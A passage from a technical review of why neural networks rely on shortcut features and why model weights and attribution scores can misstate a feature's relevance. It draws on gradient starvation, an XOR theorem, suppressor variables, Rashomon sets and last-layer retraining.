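Their simplest experiment used two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the two groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curve.

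They also proved a version of this effect for two slightly coupled features in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. "Strength" here combines predictivity with availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out, so the theorem cannot show which is responsible.

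If starvation causes the problem, preventing very large margins should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA portraits, where only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men. With the penalty, overall accuracy fell to 91.6%, but accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%. This is good evidence that the loss affects which features a network uses, although the researchers used a special form of the penalty and tuned it separately for each hair colour.

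They report a similar gain on coloured digits, from 23.7% to 68.4%, in a test that reversed the usual link between colour and label. That result bears less directly on the choice between an easy feature and a better one, because the experimenters had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data.

### When some examples contradict the shortcut

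The calculation above assumes that the easy feature fits every example. Suppose instead that this shortcut points to the right answer in 950 examples and to the wrong one in the other 50, the minority group. At the start of training, the core feature still receives a total pull of 500. The shortcut receives 475 from the majority and −25 from the minority, or 450 in all. If a step towards the shortcut changes the output a little more than a step towards the core feature, reliance on the shortcut grows faster.

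Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, state this as a condition. With α now standing for the majority's share of the examples, and β_s and β_c for the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, the shortcut dominates early training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

Early in training, the expected loss on minority examples rises above its starting value if the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature. The shortcut needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong when the majority share is 95%, but five times as strong when it is 60%. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds and measured its response to the bird and the background separately. The response to the background levelled off much sooner than the response to the bird.

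The minority eventually limits the shortcut. Suppose the network uses only the shortcut, giving margins of m to the majority and −m to the minority. The majority's pull falls as m rises, while the minority's pull in the other direction increases. They balance when

950 / (1 + e^m) = 50 / (1 + e^(−m)),

which gives m = log 19, or about 2.94. Each group then pulls with a total of 47.5. These pulls cancel for the shortcut but add up for the core feature, which still receives 95 of its original 500. The core feature is therefore short of signal but not cut off, and whether the network learns it depends on the size of the minority and the length of training.

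### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed this competition through a complete training run. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is always right, but neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, the minority group. The other values are random noise.

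The network has one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

It learns both the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches, with the logistic loss. Every step uses new examples, so memorising old ones would not help. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked how much of each neuron's input weight pointed towards the XOR pattern and how much towards x₃. They found three phases, whose lengths depend on d and the learning rate η:

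- **Phase Ia** is very short, about √(log d / d) / η steps. In each neuron, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the output weight, so the neuron pushes the output in the direction of x₃.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about log(log d) / η steps. The weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The XOR part can also grow, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network's answer is x₃ on almost every input.
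- **Phase II** takes up most of the run. The majority's margins are now large, which slows the growth of the shortcut and suppresses the XOR part even more.

In Phase II, the change in the shortcut weight w_sp at each step is approximately

η w_sp (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margins and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). As γ rises, ψ(γ) approaches 1 and the growth slows. Meanwhile, the signal that would drive XOR learning shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ).

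The theorem applies after on the order of log d / η training steps, or slightly fewer for some starting weights. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), where C is a large constant, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. As d grows, accuracy approaches 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group, where guessing would be right half the time. Without the shortcut, the network could learn XOR from about the same amount of data, so neither the difficulty of the rule nor a shortage of examples can explain the failure by itself.

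The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. It also describes the network at a particular time in training and does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

If the minority's share stays constant, the shortcut weight stops growing when γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance that gave 2.94 for a 5% minority. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough minority, the shortcut weight overshot this point and then shrank. Several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons still carried the shortcut, x₃, which may be why retraining only a network's last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

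LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated how long XOR would take to overtake the shortcut in a single idealised neuron. With γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ) and a starting XOR weight of w₀, the time is

τ* = log(√γ* / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ*].

For w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these values, in units of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Minority share | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
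| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

A rare minority can thus delay learning of the better feature until long after average accuracy looks excellent. The formula ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the margins, and there is not yet a proof that a full network with a constant minority share eventually learns XOR. The only evidence so far is this calculation and the simulations.

### Learning speed and influence after training

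Another account starts from the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training. The network's error then splits into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the error along each one shrinks at a different rate. With squared-error loss, the error along pattern i after time t is its initial value times e^(−ηκᵢt), where η is the learning rate and κᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are 10 and 1, the second error is still at 63% of its initial size when the first has fallen to 1%.

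*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this to data that fall into clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. It shows that for linear networks, patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. A shortcut that holds for most examples defines the large clusters, so the network learns it first.

The larger clusters also keep more influence when training is complete. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

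π / (v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.25, a cluster containing 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64, and one containing 5% gets 0.17. If v were zero, both weights would be 1. The imbalance therefore comes from cluster size and variation together, and longer training does not remove it.

This result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have almost no shortcut bias, because the two teams use different standards. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula minimise the average squared error, so a linear network with these weights is already optimal for its training data. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance from the model's, so they would count this network's bias as roughly zero even if it did badly on the minority group.

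Lim and colleagues also question whether large margins are the main cause of shortcut learning. A linear network trained with logistic loss and a very strong output penalty of the kind Pezeshki and colleagues propose approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. Hermann and colleagues found bias in networks trained with squared error too. Starvation under logistic loss can make reliance on a shortcut worse, but that reliance can also arise without it.

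Lim and colleagues measured availability in real photographs by how closely a set of labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions, so the test shows that the measure fits a preference they already knew about, not that it can predict a new one.

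*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to transformers, the architecture of most language models. It assumes that the loss has higher curvature in parameter directions related to syntax than in those related to meaning, and supports this with measurements. If so, syntax dominates the gradient and the model learns meaning more slowly. This could help explain why the models that Shaib and colleagues trained so readily linked sentence templates with subject areas.

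### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects which features a network learns. SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so the network learns features with strong gradients faster. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which gives weak gradients more effect than they have under SGD.

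In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on artificial data where the best boundary bends and uses two features. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only one of them, while Adam's boundary used both. They proved this difference for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Adam also did better than SGD on six datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA. But Adam does not always help. Switching to it did not help with Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents, and the image networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with it still relied on large circles and backgrounds.

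Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have used to train large language models, evens out the steps further. It treats the update to a layer as a matrix, splits it into independent directions and gives them all the same size. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain that this changes how linear networks learn. Gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

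Whether SGD or Muon does better depends on which feature is stronger. The researchers added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit, so that both the pixel and the shape identified the digit. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, because the shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first, while Muon learned both together. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

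A developer could not easily use this result to choose an optimiser. The comparison uses each network as it was when it did best on pictures without the pixel, and someone who does not know about the shortcut has no such pictures. The networks were also small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what Muon does in large models.

### Common ground and assumptions

In all these accounts, a feature can dominate a network's output early because it is easy to learn, even if another feature predicts better, and fitting the majority of examples weakens or outweighs the evidence from the minority. With more data or longer training, the better feature can catch up in Marty and colleagues' theory and in the XOR simulations, but not in Lim and colleagues' linear networks, which cannot represent a more complicated rule.

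Much of the mathematics, including the starvation theorem, Fazla and Hashemi's condition and both kernel analyses, assumes that a network's kernel stays fixed throughout training. Practical networks, however, build new internal features as they learn. The XOR theorem does not assume a fixed kernel, but it covers only a two-layer network, one particular rule and a vanishing minority.

Nearly all the theories also assume a short list of features whose strengths are known. Nobody has such a list for a photograph or a paragraph, and researchers usually infer that a feature was highly available from a network's reliance on it. The theories can explain why a network came to rely on a known shortcut, but developers cannot yet use them to predict which feature a new model will use.

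## Why the weight on a feature does not show its relevance

Theory cannot yet predict which features a new model will use, and inspecting a trained model's parameters can mislead. Even in a linear model whose features are all on the same scale, a suppressor variable can have a large coefficient without carrying any information about the answer, and models that predict equally well can have completely different coefficients.

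### A useful feature that predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show the first problem with two small examples. In Example A, the answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model receives two features:

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise. The second feature, x₂, is only noise, so a model that used it alone would be right half the time. But η₁ and η₂ are correlated, as they might be if two instruments picked up the same electrical interference, and a model can therefore use x₂ to estimate part of the error in x₁.

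Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best possible classifier for this problem, which is linear. In their plots the noise in x₁ has a variance of 0.8 and the noise in x₂ a variance of 0.5. With those values and a correlation of 0.8, the coefficients follow in four steps:

1. The covariance of the two noises is their correlation times their standard deviations, 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.506.
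2. A model that computes x₁ − b·x₂ has the output y + η₁ − b·η₂. The variance of the remaining noise is 0.8 − 2b(0.506) + 0.5b².
3. This variance is smallest when b = 0.506/0.5, or about 1.012. It is then 0.288, down from 0.8.
4. The model goes by the sign of its output, so multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number changes no decision. Dividing 1 and −1.012 by √(1 + 1.012²) gives a pair of length 1: about 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂.

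The model is wrong when the remaining noise has the opposite sign to the answer and is larger in size. If that noise has standard deviation σ, accuracy is Φ(1/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With x₁ alone, σ is √0.8 and accuracy is Φ(1.118), or 86.8%. With both features, σ is √0.288 and accuracy is Φ(1.863), or 96.9%.

So in the most accurate model, the feature that predicts nothing has the larger coefficient in absolute value. Units explain only part of this. If each feature is divided by its standard deviation, the coefficient on x₂ is still a little over half the size of the one on x₁.

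In medicine, age can be a suppressor variable like x₂. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can judge a reading better if it subtracts the usual level for the patient's age. The model then gives age a coefficient, even though old and young people are equally likely to have the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a blood marker has different normal levels in men and women. A doctor who saw that sex influenced the model's diagnosis might wrongly conclude that the disease was more common in one sex.

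In Example B, the feature x₂ is independent of the answer y, and x₁ = y − x₂. Adding the two features recovers y exactly, so the best linear model has a coefficient of 1 on each. If y is 3 and x₂ is 10, then x₁ is −7 and the output is 3. If x₂ is 20 instead, x₁ is −17 and the output is still 3. The output is independent of x₂, even though x₂ has the same coefficient as x₁.

This model relies on x₂, although observing it on ordinary data would never show this. Haufe and colleagues call the model invariant to changes in x₂, which is true of changes in the process that produces the data, because x₁ falls by the same amount that x₂ rises. But if somebody edits the x₂ column of a table and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes by the full size of the edit.

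### What an importance score should mean

These examples are at the centre of a dispute about methods that give each feature an importance score. Haufe and colleagues hold that a score should at least imply a link with the answer. They call this requirement the statistical association property. A method has it if

feature xⱼ receives a non-zero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent,

where "non-zero" means distinguishable from zero given the noise in the data. The coefficients of a linear model fail this test in both examples. So do many popular attribution methods, including most of those based on Shapley values, which divide an output among the features.

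They argue that people already read scores this way. A doctor who sees a highlighted feature wants to know whether it is a sign of the disease, and a geneticist wants to know which genes to study next. Neither can learn this from a score that may belong to a suppressor.

On the other view, a feature's score should describe the function that the model computes, whatever the data look like. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that this is not enough, but say that most existing methods aim for it. For a linear model, the influential features are those with non-zero coefficients. A common formal requirement in this tradition is that a feature must score zero if the function does not depend on it.

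A model's function alone does not show why the model uses a feature. In Example B, coefficients of 1 and 1 remove noise. If x₁ and x₂ were instead two independent measurements of y, the same coefficients would combine two pieces of evidence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the features are related in the data, and this is as true of a ten-column credit model as of a neural network.

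The two definitions suit different purposes. A researcher looking for signs of a disease needs features associated with it, and would waste effort on a suppressor. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain most carefully needs to know which features the model depends on, because a broken sensor for x₂ would spoil the model's decisions even though x₂ predicts nothing by itself. Someone advising patients on what to change needs to know what causes the disease, which neither kind of score shows. For example, treating a symptom may change the model's output without affecting the disease.

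An auditor who checks a hiring model for sex discrimination may need to know both whether the function depends on sex and whether scores differ between equally able men and women. If the rule is that sex must not enter the calculation, any dependence on sex breaks it. If the aim is that equally able men and women should get the same scores, a non-zero coefficient on sex may achieve this by removing a difference that another feature introduces. In Example B, a model without x₂ would output y − x₂, which varies with x₂.

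The association property does not help much in finding shortcuts, because a shortcut such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs is also associated with the answer. A method could satisfy the property completely and still not separate the tag from the horse. This is consistent with Haufe and colleagues, who present the property as necessary but not sufficient.

The association property can also exclude core features. In the XOR rule, neither input alone predicts the answer, so a method with this property would have to give both a score of zero. A definition that considers features one at a time seems too narrow, since one purpose that Haufe and colleagues list is discovering interactions between genes. An audit of what a model relies on should start with the model's function and examine association with the answer separately afterwards.

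Replacing each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output rejects the suppressor in both examples. In Example A, this covariance, called a "pattern", is about 0.91 for x₁ and exactly 0 for x₂. But the pattern does not measure reliance well, because a feature the model ignores will get a high score if it is correlated with one the model uses.

### Two columns with the same information

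Correlated features cause a second problem, which statisticians call collinearity. Suppose a bank records each applicant's monthly income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements, and the two columns are almost identical. The bank wants to predict a quantity that equals income plus unrelated noise. A linear model can put a coefficient of 1 on the payslip column and 0 on the other, or the reverse, or 0.5 on each, or even 3 and −2. The predictions are practically the same as long as the coefficients add up to 1.

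An accuracy test on ordinary applicants therefore cannot distinguish these models, even though they rely on different features. If the bank's payslip software started reporting weekly income, the first model would fail and the second would be unaffected.

Permutation is a standard way to measure this difference. The auditor computes the model's average loss, shuffles one column among the records while leaving everything else in place, and computes the loss again. Shuffling keeps the column's overall distribution but destroys its connection with the rest of each record. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result model reliance and define it as a ratio:

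MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (expected loss with the original data)

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The difference between the losses with and without shuffling also works and is easier to calculate here. Shuffling replaces an applicant's value x with another applicant's value x′, which changes the output by w(x′ − x), where w is the coefficient. If both income columns are scaled to have a variance of 1, and x and x′ are independent, then x′ − x has a variance of 2, so shuffling adds 2w² to the average squared error.

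| Coefficients (payslips, statements) | Added error, payslips shuffled | Added error, statements shuffled | Added error, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3, −2 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

If the original squared error were 0.5, shuffling the payslips would multiply the first model's error by five and leave the second's unchanged. The third model relies modestly on each feature, so a reader who looked at each score separately could conclude that income mattered little to it. In the last column, each applicant's two values are shuffled together, and all four models rely on income equally. Fisher and colleagues define their measure for groups of features as well as single ones, so an auditor who knows that two features carry the same information can shuffle them as a pair.

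Another common procedure is to delete a column, retrain, and see how much accuracy falls. If two columns are duplicates, deleting either one does not lower accuracy, which would suggest that neither matters. Fisher and colleagues point out that this procedure compares two different models and does not measure how much either model relies on a feature.

Permutation also detects suppressors. In Example A, shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to about 81%. This is worse than the 87% possible with x₁ alone, because the model now subtracts noise from a different record. The drop correctly measures the model's reliance on x₂, but it does not show that x₂ predicts the answer.

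### Records that could not exist

The larger numbers in the table arise because shuffling one income column creates applicants whose payslips show $9,000 a month and whose bank statements show $2,000. The model with coefficients 3 and −2 scores such an applicant as if they earned $23,000 a month. It never makes this error on real applicants, whose two figures agree.

An auditor can work out how a linear model behaves on the impossible records that permutation creates. A nonlinear model could predict anything on those records, because training never constrained its predictions there, so a high permutation score may reflect the model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

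Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among records with the same values for the other features. In their example, a model predicts promotion from age and accumulated wealth, and an analyst wants to know what wealth contributes beyond its correlation with age. The shuffled records stay plausible because each person receives the wealth of someone the same age.

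Conditional shuffling of the two income columns gives a reliance of practically zero for every model in the table. Applicants with the same income on their statements have almost the same income on their payslips, so shuffling among them changes very little. This result correctly reflects what the payslips add, but it is a badly wrong prediction of what happens to the first model when the payslip software breaks. Conditional shuffling avoids impossible records by measuring something narrower, so an auditor who fears that a column may be corrupted or manipulated still needs ordinary shuffling.

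### The Rashomon set

The income models are a small instance of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Choose a class of models F, such as all linear models, a reference model f_ref that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss L is within the tolerance:

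R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

For linear models with squared error, this set is an ellipsoid around the best solution, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, and collinearity stretches it. Suppose the two income columns have a correlation of 0.99, the answer is their average plus noise, and the tolerance is 0.01, about a hundredth of the variance that income explains. The best coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, but the set includes models whose coefficient on the payslips is as low as −0.21 or as high as 1.21. The sum of the two coefficients can move only about 0.1 either way. The data therefore tightly constrain the total weight on income but barely constrain how a model divides it between the columns.

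Model class reliance is the range of reliance within this set, from the lowest value to the highest:

[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], taken over all f in R(ε)

Reliance on the payslip column, measured as added squared error, ranges from about 0 to about 2.9 across the good models in the class. If the upper end of a feature's range is low, no good model in the class relies on the feature much, and a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class has to rely on the feature. A wide range means that a model's accuracy doesn't show how much it relies on the feature, so an auditor has to examine the particular model in use.

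Fisher and colleagues also used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary model they could not examine. It scores defendants in the United States by their risk of reoffending. Using public criminal records from Broward County, Florida, that included COMPAS scores, they measured how much any accurate model in a flexible class could rely on race and sex to predict the score. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

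This inference assumes, and the data cannot confirm, that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS. The conclusion also concerns only whether a feature is dominant overall, and a feature that is far from dominant can still decide the outcome for some defendants. Finally, the method requires searching the whole set of models for those that rely on a feature most and least. The researchers could do this for linear and kernel models but left it as an open problem for neural networks.

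### Underspecification

A Rashomon set contains every good model in a class, including many that training would never produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the models that training does produce. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters.

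A shortcut sometimes improves accuracy on data from the training source. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and those marks may reflect knowledge that is not in the picture. The most accurate model for such pictures has to use the ink, so avoiding it would lower accuracy on the usual test. In an underspecified problem, a model that avoids the shortcut would score just as well on that test, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

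Genetics provides an example of collinearity on a large scale. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. In one study, researchers built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. All the scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the scores' results in the two groups was only 0.135.

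In a second experiment, which tested reliance directly, the researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch with different seeds. They then made 20 versions of each copy by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. To see whether the models associated occupations with gender, the researchers compared how similar they rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and checked how closely the differences followed the real share of women in each job.

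That correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy also poorly predicted which models had the stronger association. BERT is now an old and small model, but the experiment's design is still convincing because only the seeds differed between models, and the test changed one word in the input instead of relying on an explanation method.

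### Same accuracy, different grounds

Two measurements from 2026 address how often this happens. For *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail trained 10,000 linear classifiers to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 random divisions of the patients into training and test sets and 100 settings of the regularisation strength for each. Regularisation here means a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. With the duplicate income columns, this penalty would break the tie in favour of coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, over 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1. It would favour the smaller coefficients regardless of whether payslips are the better evidence.

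The models averaged 98.4% accuracy, and those with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Each type is wrong on fewer than 2% of patients, so a typical pair can disagree on at most about one patient in 30. Their most important genes differed much more, with about 34 of the top 50 shared between the two ends of the penalty range. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never in that of the weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly penalised models and 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

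Within each division, every model learned from the same patients, and each penalty has only one best set of coefficients. The differences must therefore come from the penalty. The default search in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes settings from both ends, so an analyst can choose a list of genes without realizing it.

Researchers often average importance scores over many models to reduce this instability, but the average can differ from every model they trained. Bensmail simulated this practice. The averaged list typically shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the fitted models, but where the analyst had centred the range of penalties determined which model it matched. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. In a reconstruction of a published study, retrained on 20 resamples of its patients, the averaged list matched no model well.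 The closest model shared 23 of the 50 genes, and no gene ranked in the top 50 of all 20 models.

The gene rankings come from attribution methods applied to 200 patients per division, all of them hard for a separate reference model to classify. The rankings may therefore exaggerate the differences for ordinary patients. The strongly penalised models were also slightly but consistently more accurate, so the models are "equally accurate" only within the study's tolerance of one percentage point.

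*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks that gave the same answer to the same input. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks on three tables of measurements and two collections of small images. In some groups, the networks differed only in their starting parameters. In others, they differed only in the order of the training examples, or only in which neurons were randomly switched off for regularisation. For each pair of sufficiently accurate networks that agreed on an input, the researchers counted how many of the highest-scored features the two shared.

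On tabular data, networks with different starting parameters shared the fewest features. Networks usually shared more when the order of the examples or the choice of switched-off neurons varied instead. The source of randomness made less difference on image data. Varying the starting parameters often produced the smallest Rashomon sets (the sets of good networks) and the least agreement about features, so a larger set did not mean more disagreement.

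Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove different causal mechanisms. Four attribution methods gave the same general ranking, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one method, but nobody tested whether changing the highly scored features would change the networks' answers. The BERT experiment is better evidence that equally accurate networks can differ in their reliance on features, while this study suggests that they can differ even on inputs where they give the same answer.

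Making equally good models agree in their predictions would not make them rely on the same features. Haghighat and colleagues developed ways to adjust the predictions of such models until they nearly coincide, so that a loan decision no longer depends on which model a bank chose. This helps the applicant, but the model that uses only payslips and the one that uses only bank statements already agree on every ordinary applicant while relying on different columns.

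## Where a neural network holds the features it uses

A linear model has a single coefficient for each feature, but a neural network represents a feature such as the background of a photograph with many internal numbers that also help represent other features. No single number gives the background's effect on the network's output, which can depend on the rest of the picture.

### Effects that depend on other inputs

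Suppose one neuron in a bird classifier computes max(0, b + w − 1). Here b is 1 if the bird has webbed feet, w is 1 if there is water behind it, and each is otherwise 0. Adding water behind a web-footed bird raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. Adding water behind any other bird leaves the output at 0, although the coefficient on w is 1 in both cases.

An effect can also change direction. In the XOR rule, the label is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they match. LaBonte and Muthukumar give the smallest ideal network for this rule, which has four neurons:

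f(x) = ½ [ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) ]

| x₂ | Output when x₁ = −1 | Output when x₁ = +1 | Effect of raising x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

Changing x₁ reverses every decision, yet its average effect is zero. Multiplying the coefficients along each of the four paths from x₁ to the output and adding the products also gives zero, so this calculation from the parameters doesn't reveal the network's reliance on x₁ either.

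Not every network has strong interactions between features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a network's output for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so a given background had about the same effect behind any bird. Learning this required running the network on edited pictures, because no single parameter contains the background's effect.

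### Superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer on the way from input to output. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. Networks may need to represent more features than they have neurons, in which case they can't give each feature its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, they instead give each feature a direction in the space of activations and let the directions overlap.

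For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers A exactly. If B and C are both present, their directions add to (−1, 0), and each gets a reading of only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when few features occur together.

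The first neuron responds to all three features, and B is spread over both neurons. Someone who tried to remove B by switching off the second neuron would reduce both B and C to (−0.5, 0), and the network could no longer distinguish them.

### Information that is present but unused

A linear probe tests whether a layer contains information about a feature. The auditor runs examples labelled for the feature through the network, records the layer's activations and trains a linear model to predict the feature from them. If the model predicts well on new examples, the feature is decodable from that layer.

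A feature that can be decoded from a layer doesn't necessarily affect the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for the bird and one for the background, and the next layer multiplies the background neuron by zero. A probe on the first layer can identify the background perfectly, but changing the background won't change the decision. For the same reason, Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner almost perfectly from their hip X-ray features but still needed matched test sets to find out whether the fracture predictions depended on the scanner.

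A probe can succeed even when the layer has no separate information about the feature. If the layer represents only the bird, and 95% of the birds in the auditor's pictures stand in their usual habitat, a probe can use the bird to predict the background correctly 95% of the time.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the effect of such correlations using a network trained to classify skin lesions. They removed every training picture that showed a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned the lens as a sign of melanoma. They then pasted lenses into the audit pictures and varied how strongly the lens's presence correlated with the melanoma label. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's probe score also rose, reaching 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. The network did not change, so the rise came from the audit data.

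### Retraining the last layer

Core features can also be present but underused. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data that contain a shortcut.
2. Discard its last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the activations below it, and keep everything else fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

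The new layer can only use features the network already computes. If accuracy on the minority group rises sharply, the core feature must have been available to the old last layer, which gave it too little weight. The researchers measured the lowest accuracy of any group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds on land. They also measured average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training.

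| Dataset | Lowest group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic or neutral | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird stood in its usual habitat. Its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% when they mixed the backgrounds, but about 94% when they replaced every background with plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only slightly higher on the grey pictures, at 94.7%.

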